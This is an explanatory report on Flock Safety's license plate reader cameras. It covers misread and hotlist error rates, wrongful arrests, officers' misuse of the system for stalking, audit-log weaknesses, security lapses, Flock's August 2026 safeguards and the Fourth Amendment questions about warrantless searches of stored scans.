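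Neither number comes with a sample size or test conditions, so it is hard to choose between them. IPVM has complained that Flock won't let it buy a camera to test, so it is unclear what equipment or images IPVM used in 2021. Even a 10 percent error rate would produce far fewer false alerts than the figure suggests. If the software gets the state wrong, it will usually miss a wanted car. It sends police after an innocent driver only when a wanted car from the mistaken state has the same plate number.

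Hotlist errors are harder to spot because the plate does match. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (July 2026) examined two months of alerts from readers inside patrol cars. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched but then found that the car wasn't stolen. Over the same period, alerts led them to 337 stolen cars, about two for every alert on a car that wasn't stolen.

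The inspector general counted 161 alerts but found that the department doesn't fully record how officers respond to them, so the number of stops is unknown. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats the 161 alerts as 161 people pulled over. The inspector general's count doesn't cover Flock's pole-mounted cameras, but outdated hotlists would affect any vendor. Many plates stayed on a hotlist after police had recovered the car, so the driver at risk was often the victim of the original theft. The department blamed delays by other police agencies and by owners.

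Landes reports in *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* that police repeatedly stopped a driver named Kyle Dausman because a clerk's typing error had confused two similar plates. The local police couldn't remove him from the state's crime database, so every camera that read his plate correctly was likely to flag him again.

### The Roseville review

The most detailed count of misreads comes from Roseville, California, a suburb of Sacramento. Its police reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 about cars that were supposedly stolen or connected to a felony. The Roseville Police Department found that 416 were correct and 1,011, or 71 percent, were misreads. (Multiplying 1,427 by the rounded percentage gives 1,013.)

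The number of drivers endangered may be lower than 1,011, because the cameras sometimes misread the same plate repeatedly. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that they read the 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, and that a police supervisor joked about having memorized the plate. In April 2025, after the period under review, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates it had flagged the previous week were wrong, according to the public relations firm Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*.

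Flock doesn't dispute the count but says Roseville is unusual. *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (Carscoops, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the city asked for rear-facing cameras, put them higher and farther from traffic than Flock normally recommends, and was using older hardware. Height, distance and old hardware could all make plates harder to read. The cameras' direction is a weaker excuse, because cameras in about 20 states have to read rear plates, since drivers there have no front ones. Roseville chose rear-facing cameras to avoid photographing drivers' faces. If Flock is right that this reduces accuracy, cities have to choose between fewer misreads and more privacy.

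One city's results can't establish the national error rate. But Flock could support its explanation by publishing the same count for several cities that followed its installation advice.

### Nine errors in a million alerts

In August 2026, Langley wrote that Flock's safeguards result in "fewer than 9 human-reported errors for every 1 million alerts". At that rate, Roseville's 1,427 alerts should have included about 0.01 errors, and the city would see one error about every 150 years. Its police found almost 79,000 times as many errors as expected at that rate.

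The two figures can both be accurate because they count different things. Roseville counted every alert in which the software had misread the plate, while Flock counts only errors that a person reported. Flock's count therefore leaves out misreads that an officer notices in the picture but doesn't report, as well as misreads in alerts that nobody opens.

Oakland police probably leave many alerts unopened, and they switched off some of their stolen-car alerts. According to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, the city's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, including over 620,000 about stolen vehicles or plates. At Flock's rate, people would have reported fewer than ten errors in the city that year. So few reports could mean that the cameras were very accurate or that officers ignored most of the alerts.

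Oakland's total also shows that the number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of stolen cars. The city averaged about 52,000 stolen-vehicle and stolen-plate alerts a month, while Flock says it detected just over 20,000 stolen cars nationwide in July 2026. Many of Oakland's alerts must have been repeats or mistakes. A stolen car that passes 30 cameras can set off 30 alerts, and counting them all makes Flock's rate of reported errors look lower.

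Unreported errors aren't the whole explanation, because Roseville's police did complain to Flock about misreads. If Flock had counted all 1,011 as human-reported errors, it would have needed more than 112 million alerts to keep its rate below nine per million, even if no other city had reported any. The company may count only reports submitted in a particular way, or only alerts from a more recent period. Langley's post doesn't give the dates or the number of alerts behind his figure.

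Security Management's *Clocking Flock* says the magazine couldn't verify the claim. Jon Polly, a security industry executive it consulted, was skeptical because he thinks Flock's cameras depend heavily on light and weather and struggle with fast-moving cars. Anyone with access to the photographs could test the claim by drawing 1,000 alerts at random from many cities, comparing each picture with the plate on the hotlist, and asking the agency that listed the car whether it was still wanted. That sample would be enough to estimate the share of wrong alerts to within about three percentage points.

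### Why an accurate camera can send mostly wrong alerts

Critics also use Flock's general accuracy figures to estimate how often its cameras fail. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, starts from a claim of 99 percent accuracy and calculates 200 million mistakes a month. The Institute for Justice starts from Flock's statement that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates and calculates more than a billion. The two percentages could describe the same camera, because one that reads each character correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would read all seven characters of a plate correctly about 93 percent of the time.

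Most misreads never affect a driver, because the incorrect plate number isn't on a hotlist. But the few that match one can easily outnumber the correct alerts, since very few passing cars are wanted.

Suppose a million cars pass a city's cameras, 100 of them are on a hotlist, and the cameras read 93 percent of plates correctly. The police get 93 correct alerts. The cameras also misread the plates of about 70,000 cars that aren't on the hotlist. If one in 300 of those misreads matches a plate on the hotlist, the police get another 233 alerts, all false. That makes 71 percent of the alerts false, as in Roseville, although only about one in 4,300 cars not on the hotlist triggered one.

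The one-in-300 chance is an assumption, but the example shows why Roseville's result doesn't mean that its cameras misread 71 percent of plates. The share of false alerts also depends on how many cars are wanted. If 1,000 of the million cars were wanted instead of 100, and nothing else changed, the cameras would send 930 correct alerts and 233 false ones, so 20 percent of the alerts would be wrong.

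A vendor can reduce false alerts by holding back doubtful reads, but it will also miss some wanted cars. Langley says Flock gives each read a confidence score and doesn't send officers alerts based on low scores. Either Flock introduced or improved this filter after Roseville's review, or the software gave high scores to many wrong reads.

### Three wrongful arrests

In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2. The misread plate matched a hotlist and triggered an alert. Police stopped Upchurch at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Gadget Review puts his settlement at $35,000. Nothing suggests that the hotlist entry itself was wrong. The officers trusted the alert, but comparing a single digit on the car's plate with the one they were looking for would have shown them that they had the wrong driver.

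In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched by vehicle fingerprint. Flock correctly identified a red Alfa Romeo, but it was the wrong car, and officers arrested all three people in it. One of them, Hugo Parra, spent nearly a month in jail, although the scan placed his friend's car five miles from the crime. Landes reports in *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* that the camera recorded the car 23 seconds after the real suspect fled. To cover five miles in that time, it would have had to travel at about 780 miles an hour.

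The database returned a car of the right make and color, but the recorded time and place should have ruled it out. The officers apparently gave more weight to the resemblance. Flock could have its software warn users when a car couldn't have reached a camera in time, since that calculation needs only the distance and the two times.

The third arrest followed a crash on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida, on October 4, 2025. The driver of a Dodge Durango hit a motorcycle and fled, and three people died: the motorcyclist, a deputy county administrator and his wife. Investigators found maroon paint on a vehicle the Durango had struck. A witness described a maroon SUV and gave part of its plate number, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

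Flock's cameras recorded Lindsey Isaacs's black Durango in the area around the time of a crash, but its plate didn't match. *Flock Camera Error Led To Innocent Florida Woman's 13 Days In Jail* (2026) reports that the Florida Highway Patrol impounded the SUV, claiming it was damaged, and arrested Isaacs, then 23, six months later. Reason says the Durango had no visible damage. Isaacs faced eight felony counts, including vehicular homicide, and a possible life sentence.

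Isaacs spent 13 days in jail. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that she got out on bond after the state said it lacked the evidence to hold her until trial. Her lawyer argued her innocence with a time-distance analysis, which tests whether a car could have traveled between known points in the time available. FlaglerLive's *Charges Dropped in Crash that Claimed Lives of Jorge and Nancy Salinas* (2026) reports that prosecutors gave notice on May 22, 2026, that they would not charge her. Police booked another driver that night. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida Woman wrongly arrested for deadly hit-and-run shares experience* reports that Isaacs has since sued the Highway Patrol. She also testified at the September Senate hearing.

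There is no sign that the Flock camera misread Isaacs's plate or recorded the wrong place, though some headlines call this a camera error. The database showed investigators a Durango near the crash, but it could not show them any Durango that hadn't passed a camera. The investigators chose to treat her presence as evidence of guilt. In ClickOrlando's *Wrong Woman Jailed in Deadly I-4 Hit-and-Run* (2026), Highway Patrol investigators suggest that witnesses may have gotten the SUV's color wrong. That could explain why they first looked for a black one, but not why they arrested Isaacs when they had maroon paint and a partial plate that pointed to somebody else.

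### Whether an officer's check is enough

Langley describes an alert as "a lead, not a conclusion" and calls the officer who confirms the plate the final safeguard. Roseville's record is good evidence that this can work. Its dispatchers compare the picture with the hotlist and call the agency that listed the car. An officer must then see the actual plate and read it back to the dispatcher before making a stop. The department says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

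Roseville had time to check these alerts carefully because it got about two a day. Oakland averaged 1,700 a day about stolen vehicles and plates. A department with that many alerts has to ignore most of them or check them less thoroughly than Roseville does. Fewer false alerts would therefore also make the human check more reliable, because officers would have more time for it.

California law doesn't require officers to verify an alert before a stop, though Red Banyan lists Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky as states that do. Los Angeles policy tells officers to try to verify alerts first, but 404 Media reports that they often don't. Skipping this step can have serious consequences because officers there often treat a hotlist match as a high-risk stop, which means calling for backup and air support and ordering the driver out of the car.

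The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records for wrongful stops involving fixed plate readers and found at least 27 since 2018. In nearly two thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. Short, polite stops rarely make the news, so the total is almost certainly too low, and the share involving drawn guns may be too high for wrongful stops in general. The institute has since expanded its list to 37 incidents, but one of these is the Roseville review, which found no wrongful stops.

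Oak Park, Illinois, regularly reported on the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert, including those that no journalist heard about. In a typical reporting period, a third or more of these stops ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem. The village ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

Comparing the plate with the alert would not have prevented most of the cases the institute found. Machine errors accounted for about a third, and the rest involved officers who entered wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed them. If a hotlist is out of date, a careful officer can confirm the plate and still stop an innocent driver. Calling the agency that listed the car may catch the error, but not if that agency hasn't corrected its record.

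The Minnesota stop that prompted Langley's defense shows how a bad hotlist entry can mislead officers even when they have time to check it. Police in Plymouth tracked Joel Feder, an editor at The Drive who was test-driving a Range Rover, for days before they detained him and his wife in a store parking lot in June 2026. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, reports that a Flock camera had wrongly marked the car as stolen. But Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, recounts that a California police department had put an incomplete plate number on the hotlist, so part of Feder's plate was enough to match. Reading his full plate number to the California department could have exposed the problem before the stop.

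Checking a plate helps even less when police start with a description of a car. In September 2026, a driver in Lexington, Kentucky, told police that a dark Ram 2500 had been involved in a road-rage incident, and they used Flock to look for it. Armed officers then surrounded the wrong house at 4 a.m., according to *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case* (Hughes, 2026). Even a correct reading of the plate on the truck they found would not have shown whether its driver had done anything. Police needed evidence from the incident itself, such as a partial plate, damage to the truck or a witness who recognized the driver.

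## Misuse by officers, security flaws and the safeguards

On August 2, 2026, The Washington Post reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 law enforcement officers of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products. In 26 cases, according to the text reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), investigators said the officers were spying on current or former partners, a former partner's new partner, or women they wanted to meet. The true number may be higher, because in other cases the authorities haven't said whom the officers were looking for.

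The Institute for Justice keeps longer lists. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* covers only romantic stalking and, by November 2026, had about 70 entries dated June 2025 or later. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is broader and had grown to 197 incidents by September. That total is a poor measure of stalking because it also includes wrongful stops, officers who looked up their own cars, and a camera on city property in Millcreek, Utah, whose installer the city couldn't identify.

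### The police chief in Braselton

Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, dated Michael Steffman, the police chief of nearby Braselton, until late 2023. After they broke up, he kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. She put cameras around her home, checked the walls with a hidden-camera detector, and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for trackers. In July 2024, Steffman admitted by text that he had looked her up on Flock and promised not to do it again.

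Months later Bakely heard about Have I Been Flocked, the website that posts police audit logs, and entered her plate number. Steffman had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. His searches for her car continued for about 13 months, until August 2025, so most of them apparently came after his promise.

That August she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but found no evidence that he was still stalking her, and suggested she complain to the sheriff's office. The sheriff's office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, whose agents arrested Steffman in November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers. He died in April 2026 in what officials said was a suicide, so no court ruled on the charges.

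In a TED Talk that month, Langley mentioned a police chief in northern Georgia who had used Flock to track a former partner. He said audit logs had helped investigators, and took this as evidence that the safeguards work. He weighed such cases against the million investigations Flock says it supports each year and called them "a trade-off that I can make". The logs preserved the evidence, but nobody stopped the searches for more than a year, and the chief was the person best placed to order a review of Braselton's logs.

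Bakely could find the searches only because police had released logs that included plate numbers. The ACLU's model law would make audit logs public with the plates blacked out, which would protect drivers from curious strangers but also keep someone like Bakely from finding searches for her own car. A legislature could let registered owners ask who has searched for their plates, perhaps after a delay so that suspects don't learn of an ongoing investigation.

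### How other cases came to light

The Institute for Justice writes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the stalking cases it lists, and that most came out after victims went to the police. It often doesn't say how a case was discovered, but it credits audits in six cases and reporters in five. Some of those reporters had noticed odd patterns in public search logs. In Milwaukee, two people found their own plates on Have I Been Flocked and learned that an officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. Milwaukee's police later revoked most officers' access to Flock.

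Some officers allegedly ran so many searches that even a glance at the logs should have raised suspicion. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained a 100-count felony indictment against an officer who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his former girlfriend and people she knew. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches.

Officers have also run searches on behalf of other people. San Jose police fired an officer who allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

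Punishment depends on where an officer works. A former deputy in California is serving six years for stalking, unauthorized access to data and other crimes against his former fiancée. A sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's car several times a day and said he was checking the system's reliability. Idaho's attorney general declined to charge him, saying that misuse of a plate reader isn't a standalone crime there.

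### Reasons that explain nothing

Officers must give a reason before each search. Flock Safety's *How Flock Builds Transparency into Public Safety Technology* (2026) presents this requirement as a guardrail against completely open-ended queries, but in practice officers have been able to type almost anything as the reason.

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, ran 230,000 searches in two years. The Institute for Justice learned through its lawsuit against the city that officers gave the reason as "cj," "stolen" or "inv" for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la," and nobody noticed. An auditor who sees "stolen" at least knows what to look for, but "inv," presumably short for "investigation," could describe any search an officer is allowed to make. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85 percent of the reasons in the city police department's logs were a single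 word and that officers had linked fewer than 3 percent of searches to a criminal case. In Connecticut, Inside Investigator's *Silent Watchers* describes logs that are often redacted as well as vague.

A more specific reason can also be false. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labeling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He wanted to know whether she had gone to an abortion clinic, according to an affidavit. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

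A case number is harder to fake, because a supervisor can open the file and see whether the plate belongs there. In July 2025 Flock let departments require one. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that a case number should be standard for every search because it would "make lying harder and detection easier," at least in a department "well-managed enough to care". Langley had resisted making case numbers mandatory but changed his mind in August 2026. "We got this one wrong," he told Engadget, according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*.

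An officer can still enter the number of a real case to justify an improper search. In Goodyear, Arizona, an officer resigned while the department was investigating his use of Flock, and reporters found that he had searched for a female crime victim's plates 36 times. Her case presumably had a number that he could have entered each time. A supervisor would have to ask why he needed so many searches, as well as check that the case existed.

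### Who reads the audit logs

Reading every entry is impractical in a large department. Reviewing Norfolk's 230,000 searches at one minute each would take more than 3,800 hours, about one employee's full working time for both years, and a minute isn't long enough to check a case file. The Institute for Justice (2026) says that understaffing in Norfolk has made effective review impossible. Reviewing a random sample would be much less work. If one search in 100 were improper, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one improper search.

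To help agencies catch misuse, Flock released a tool called Audit Assistance in April 2026 at no extra charge. The software looks for activity outside an agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), which reproduces a company announcement. It can flag an officer who keeps searching for the same car or who searches while off duty, and then notify a supervisor. Flock says that police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct.

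The tool should be good at detecting someone who searches for one woman hundreds of times in the middle of the night, but it is likely to be worse at detecting an officer who looks up a former partner twice during a shift. It may also miss personal searches in a department where they are common, since they would be part of that department's typical usage.

Supervisors still have to work out which unusual searches are improper. ABC News reports that the Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, but then linked some of those to homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest warrants. Supervisors who see many false alarms may start dismissing them, as Oakland's police did with stolen-car alerts.

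People who review use of the system can also abuse it. An IT employee of the University of Georgia police, who had administrative access to Flock, ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock with misconduct in office, over allegations that he had used the system to track someone.

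An audit log can also attribute a search to the wrong person. Prosecutors in Indianapolis accuse an officer of tracking his former wife more than 1,000 times under a colleague's login. In early August 2026, Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory, so users must now prove their identity a second way, such as with a code sent to their phone. That makes a stolen password much less useful, but it won't prevent misuse if a colleague shares the code or leaves a computer logged in.

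### Why arrests don't show how much misuse police catch

David Ulevitch, a partner at Flock's investor Andreessen Horowitz, told the Post that its 40-odd Flock cases were "truly a nonissue", because the country has hundreds of thousands of police officers. Even among Flock's 140,000 active users, 46 officers would be about one in 3,000. But both comparisons count only the officers who got caught, so they understate the rate of misuse unless police caught nearly everyone who misused the system.

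The ACLU points out that no one can tell from arrests whether Flock and its auditing tools catch "95 percent of violators or 5 percent". With 50 officers arrested, about three others who misused plate readers would remain uncaught at the higher rate, and 950 at the lower rate.

A rising number of arrests is just as hard to interpret. Twenty-seven of the roughly 70 cases on the Institute for Justice's stalking list are dated August or September 2026, the two months after the Post's investigation. Some of those cases concern searches made over months or years, so much of the rise must have come from police and reporters looking harder. Flock says that more misuse was also identified after it introduced its audit tool. That increase is encouraging but doesn't show how much misuse remains.

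Researchers could estimate the total number of offenders by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose audits in one state catch 40 officers, while victims and reporters separately expose 30, including six the audits also caught. The audits found a fifth of those 30, so the 40 they caught are probably about a fifth of all offenders, which would put the total at about 200. The true total would probably be higher, because an officer who often runs improper searches is easier to catch by either method than one who rarely does.

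The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test Audit Assistance. Flock could make this fairly easy, since Langley says the company keeps audit records forever. The evaluator could run the software on logs from before April 2026, which include searches by officers whom police later caught by other means, and count how many of those officers it flags and how long it would have taken to flag each one. The evaluator could also hide realistic improper searches among normal ones to test whether the software detects misuse that nobody has reported. Neither test would show whether a supervisor acts on a warning.

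### What transparency portals leave out

According to Langley, about 30 percent of the police agencies that use Flock have published a transparency portal. Have I Been Flocked's *Footage Sharing Network* estimates that less than a fifth of government customers have one, and that only some of those report their sharing agreements. The estimates may differ because government customers include more than police departments, or because the website's estimate is older.

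A Flock representative told KVRR, a North Dakota television station, that police departments "can decide what specific information they share with the community" on their portals. KVRR's *Counting the Flock* found large differences between Fargo and two neighboring cities. After a Flock representative called the company's product the "most transparent law enforcement tool in the country", the ACLU of Rhode Island responded that Flock makes the portals hard to find and that local police leave information out.

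In November the nonpartisan Pew Research Center examined what the public can learn about Flock. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) relies on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, for the number and location of the cameras. A local report on the analysis, *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026), says that questions remain about data sharing, retention and investigative results. These questions matter even in Auburn and Ithaca, New York, which have voted to cut ties with Flock, because without answers residents can't fully judge the system their officials gave up or decide what rules a replacement would need.

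A town that audits its own searches can still check only part of what happens to its scans. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that looks for unusual searches, and a portal. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from a site that campaigns against the cameras, argues that none of these safeguards covers the outside agencies that search the town's scans. Bluffton can see another department's search in its own audit log, but only that department, or an auditor with authority over it, can open the case file to check whether the stated reason is true.

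### The security record

Security flaws could expose scans to people outside the police. Flock says its cloud platform, where it stores customers' scans, has never been compromised. In a post on the company's website, its security chief calls online claims of hacking false or misleading. The critic van Pelt (2026) replies in *Has Flock Been Hacked?* that Flock's claim about its cloud leaves out flaws in the devices, exposed networks and access by contractors.

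That claim does not cover several problems. In late 2025, Flock accidentally left live video feeds open to the internet, so viewing them required no break-in. AKAOMA's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists eight vulnerabilities in Flock products that were added to a public catalog of software vulnerabilities that September and October. In November, a researcher compiled published findings about Flock's plate readers, audio detectors and other hardware. Flock Safety (2025) responded that it was committed to continuously improving security and had signed a federal pledge to build products that are secure by design.

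A stolen camera provided the clearest evidence that devices in the field can hold sensitive records. Hackers extracted 1.6 million images from it, according to *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026), though the expert said they had not breached the cloud. Flock Safety's *Has Flock Been Hacked?* describes the images on a device as "limited" in number. But an average Flock camera makes about 5,500 scans a day, with six to 12 images each, so 1.6 million images would be about 24 to 48 days of traffic. Deleting scans from the cloud after seven days protects drivers much less if the camera itself still holds images from the previous month.

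Flock's own staff have also had access to customers' cameras. Sales employees in Dunwoody, Georgia, demonstrated the system with cameras at real places, including a children's gymnastics center, playgrounds, schools and a pool. They were allowed to log in, which is troubling because strong passwords don't protect children from being watched by authorized users. Barrientos reports in *Flock Safety's Fake Police Unit Searched Real City Cameras* that Flock also created a fictitious police unit and used it to search real city cameras for religious symbols and political stickers. Flock has to test its software, but it could use staged footage or ask the town first.

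### The Bishop Fox review

In February 2026 Flock announced that it had hired the security firm Bishop Fox to attack its systems and look for weaknesses. The testers worked from January 12 to March 27 and covered cameras, mobile apps, cloud systems and all of Flock's source code. They found two critical flaws and seven of high severity. Flock says it fixed all nine and that Bishop Fox verified the fixes.

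In August Langley promised to publish a summary in September, and Flock released *Flock Security Testing 2026* on September 22. Van Pelt (2026) reports in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* that the full report is available only to customers, and objects that Flock had originally said it would communicate the findings transparently. Companies have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but that reason is weaker once they have fixed the flaws. Flock could at least have told the public what kinds of data the two critical flaws put at risk.

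On the day the summary appeared, a website published the names, types and locations of Flock customers' devices as of December 2025. Flock told customers that the data came from an outside mapping service and included no plate images, video or criminal justice records. Flock said a man who had reported an exposed access key in November 2025 had also used it to take the data. The company had closed his report in December after finding "no indication of unauthorized access".

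Flock said in its summary that nobody outside the company had accessed customer data "as a result of this testing". Three days later, its lawyers wrote that an outsider had obtained confidential information belonging to Flock and its customers. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the summary covers only the test and the flaws it found. Van Pelt argues that Flock either missed the download or knew about it and kept quiet. Flock's notice supports the first explanation, which is more innocent but still a bad sign. Flock asks police departments to review their logs, yet it apparently failed to notice a stranger downloading its customers' data.

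Many of the locations were already on volunteer maps, so their release probably did drivers little harm. In August Flock also opened a program that promises researchers credit for finding flaws and a safe way to report them. Van Pelt notes that as of October 3 the company's security advisories page still listed none.

### The August 2026 safeguards

Flock announced the changes in Langley's August 13 post, eleven days after the Post's investigation. The table lists the main changes, the ACLU's responses and what had happened by early December.

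| Change | What Flock announced | The ACLU's answer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day default | A shorter recommended retention period | Perhaps a step in the right direction, but 48 hours would be better | Default since August 13; existing customers keep their old periods |
| Evidence Mode | Detectives can preserve scans for an active investigation | Helpful if it keeps only evidence, harmful if it keeps everything officers search | Promised for the weeks after August 13 |
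| Offense filters | A town can choose which kinds of investigation other agencies may search its cameras for | Not new, and officers can enter a false purpose | Introduced in August |
| Required audits | All police customers must use Audit Assistance | Sensible, but nobody independent has tested the tool | Mandatory by January 1, 2027 |
| Lockouts | The software suspends a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them | Its demand for an independent test applies here too | No start date in the announcement |
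| Case codes | Officers must enter one for every search, except in emergencies | Requiring a reason has already failed to prevent abuse | Mandatory by January 1, 2027 |

The change to retention got the most attention but may affect the fewest people. Langley wrote that existing customers would keep their "current, democratically approved retention periods," so a town that kept scans for 30 days in July still does unless it chooses to change. New customers get the seven-day default, but Langley told Bloomberg that Flock rarely adds new cities. To get existing customers to switch, Flock mainly offers them free use of Evidence Mode. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) still calls the new default the most consequential of the changes, because Flock has sometimes charged extra for longer retention and some towns won't want to pay.

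Evidence Mode could become a problem when Flock starts requiring case codes. Langley wrote that detectives will preserve "specific" data, which suggests they choose what to keep. But the ACLU quotes another Flock statement that the system preserves data "when a search is tied to a case number". Nearly every search will have a case code from January, so if the second statement is accurate, Flock would preserve the results of almost every search, including scans of innocent drivers who happened to match a description. Flock could clear this up by saying whether a detective has to select each scan and when the system deletes it.

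Offense filters, like typed reasons, depend on officers being honest. With a filter, a town could let outsiders search for stolen cars and violent criminals but not for immigration enforcement. The ACLU says that an earlier filter failed because officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe," and that a later drop-down menu just gave them a list of acceptable answers. Still, an officer who picks "stolen vehicle" from a menu has made a specific claim that an auditor can check. Combined with a genuine case code, the filter would make it much easier to prove afterward that an officer gave a false reason, though it wouldn't stop the search.

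Lockouts are the only safeguard in the package designed to interrupt misuse without waiting for a supervisor. Hundreds of late-night searches for one car would be an obvious trigger, and a lockout might have ended the searches for Bakely within days. But an administrator would have had to be willing to keep the police chief locked out. Flock could alert someone outside the department, such as a city attorney or a state auditor, whenever it locks out a chief or an administrator.

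Emergencies need an exception because an officer looking for an abducted child may not have a case number yet. Flock will let officers skip the code in an emergency and will flag each such search for review. That seems a fair compromise if emergencies remain a small share of searches. An agency that labeled a third of its searches emergencies would have recreated the old system.

Other critics mostly objected that police would still be supervising themselves. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, called the package "window dressing" and wants judges to decide when officers may search. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described it as a cosmetic change to the old "Just Trust Us" policy. EFF asked what would stop Flock from reversing the changes. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the changes were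 better than the alternative but still wanted judicial checks and continuing democratic debate about the rules.

The criticism is strongest for safeguards that customers can opt out of, such as the retention period. It is weaker for those Flock makes mandatory, because requiring them means giving up its old position that it isn't its job to "police the police". On August 2, about one in four agencies had turned on Audit Assistance, and 11 days later Flock put the figure at more than a third. Without the requirement, the rest would probably have taken much longer to turn it on.

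In early December, the requirements for audits and case codes were still a few weeks from taking effect, so it was too soon to judge them. When Flock announced layoffs on December 2, it also promised a new product within weeks to protect against misuse of its plate readers, but ABC News reports that it didn't say how the protections would work. Logs from January onward should make it possible to count the searches that carry a case code, but auditors will need to open the case files to check how many of those codes belong to a real case involving the car searched for.

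## Whether searching the records without a warrant is constitutional

Flock's new safeguards mostly catch an improper search after an officer has run it. A warrant would require police to persuade a judge before the search that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and courts generally read it to require a warrant when police are looking for such evidence.

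Only some of what police look at counts as a Fourth Amendment search. An officer can watch traffic from a street corner all day without a warrant, for example. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If looking up a car's stored scans does that, officers normally need a warrant. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment lets them look up a car on a hunch, and drivers have to rely on state law, department policy and Flock's software for protection.

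### From one trip to a record of every trip

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car carrying the drum to a cabin. The Supreme Court ruled that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy "in his movements from one place to another", because anyone along the road could have seen the car. It left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" would be different. In a case about Norfolk's Flock cameras, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) treats that question as decisive for plate readers.

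In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its location for four weeks. The Court ruled for the suspect because officers had trespassed on his property, and Flock's cameras involve no such trespass. But five of the nine justices, in two opinions, thought that tracking a car for that long invades privacy even if no one touches it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed trips a tracker would reveal, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting or a mosque.

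The Supreme Court adopted that view, at least for phones, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained phone company records without a warrant, which gave 12,898 locations for Carpenter's phone over 127 days, or about 101 a day. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Such records let police retrace the movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time, which no team of officers could have done. But the Court called its decision narrow and said it wasn't questioning conventional tools "such as security cameras". Plate readers are hard to classify because each camera works much like a security camera, while the database works more like the phone records.

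In the closest precedent, Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph about 90 percent of the city from airplanes for an estimated 12 hours a day and keep the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, but police could follow a dot from place to place and use other evidence to identify the person. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, ruled by a narrow majority that looking at the data was a Fourth Amendment search. Like Flock, the program photographed everyone on public streets and stored the pictures in case police needed them later.

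### The mosaic argument

Lawyers call the reasoning behind these rulings the mosaic theory, which holds that many pieces of information can together reveal what no single piece does. One scan of a car near a church reveals almost nothing about its driver. But a federal appeals court argued, at an earlier stage of the *Jones* case, that someone who knows all of another person's travels can tell whether he is "a weekly church goer, a heavy drinker, a regular at the gym" or a medical patient, "and not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts". Marlow's worry about the man who drives to Alcoholics Anonymous is a version of this argument.

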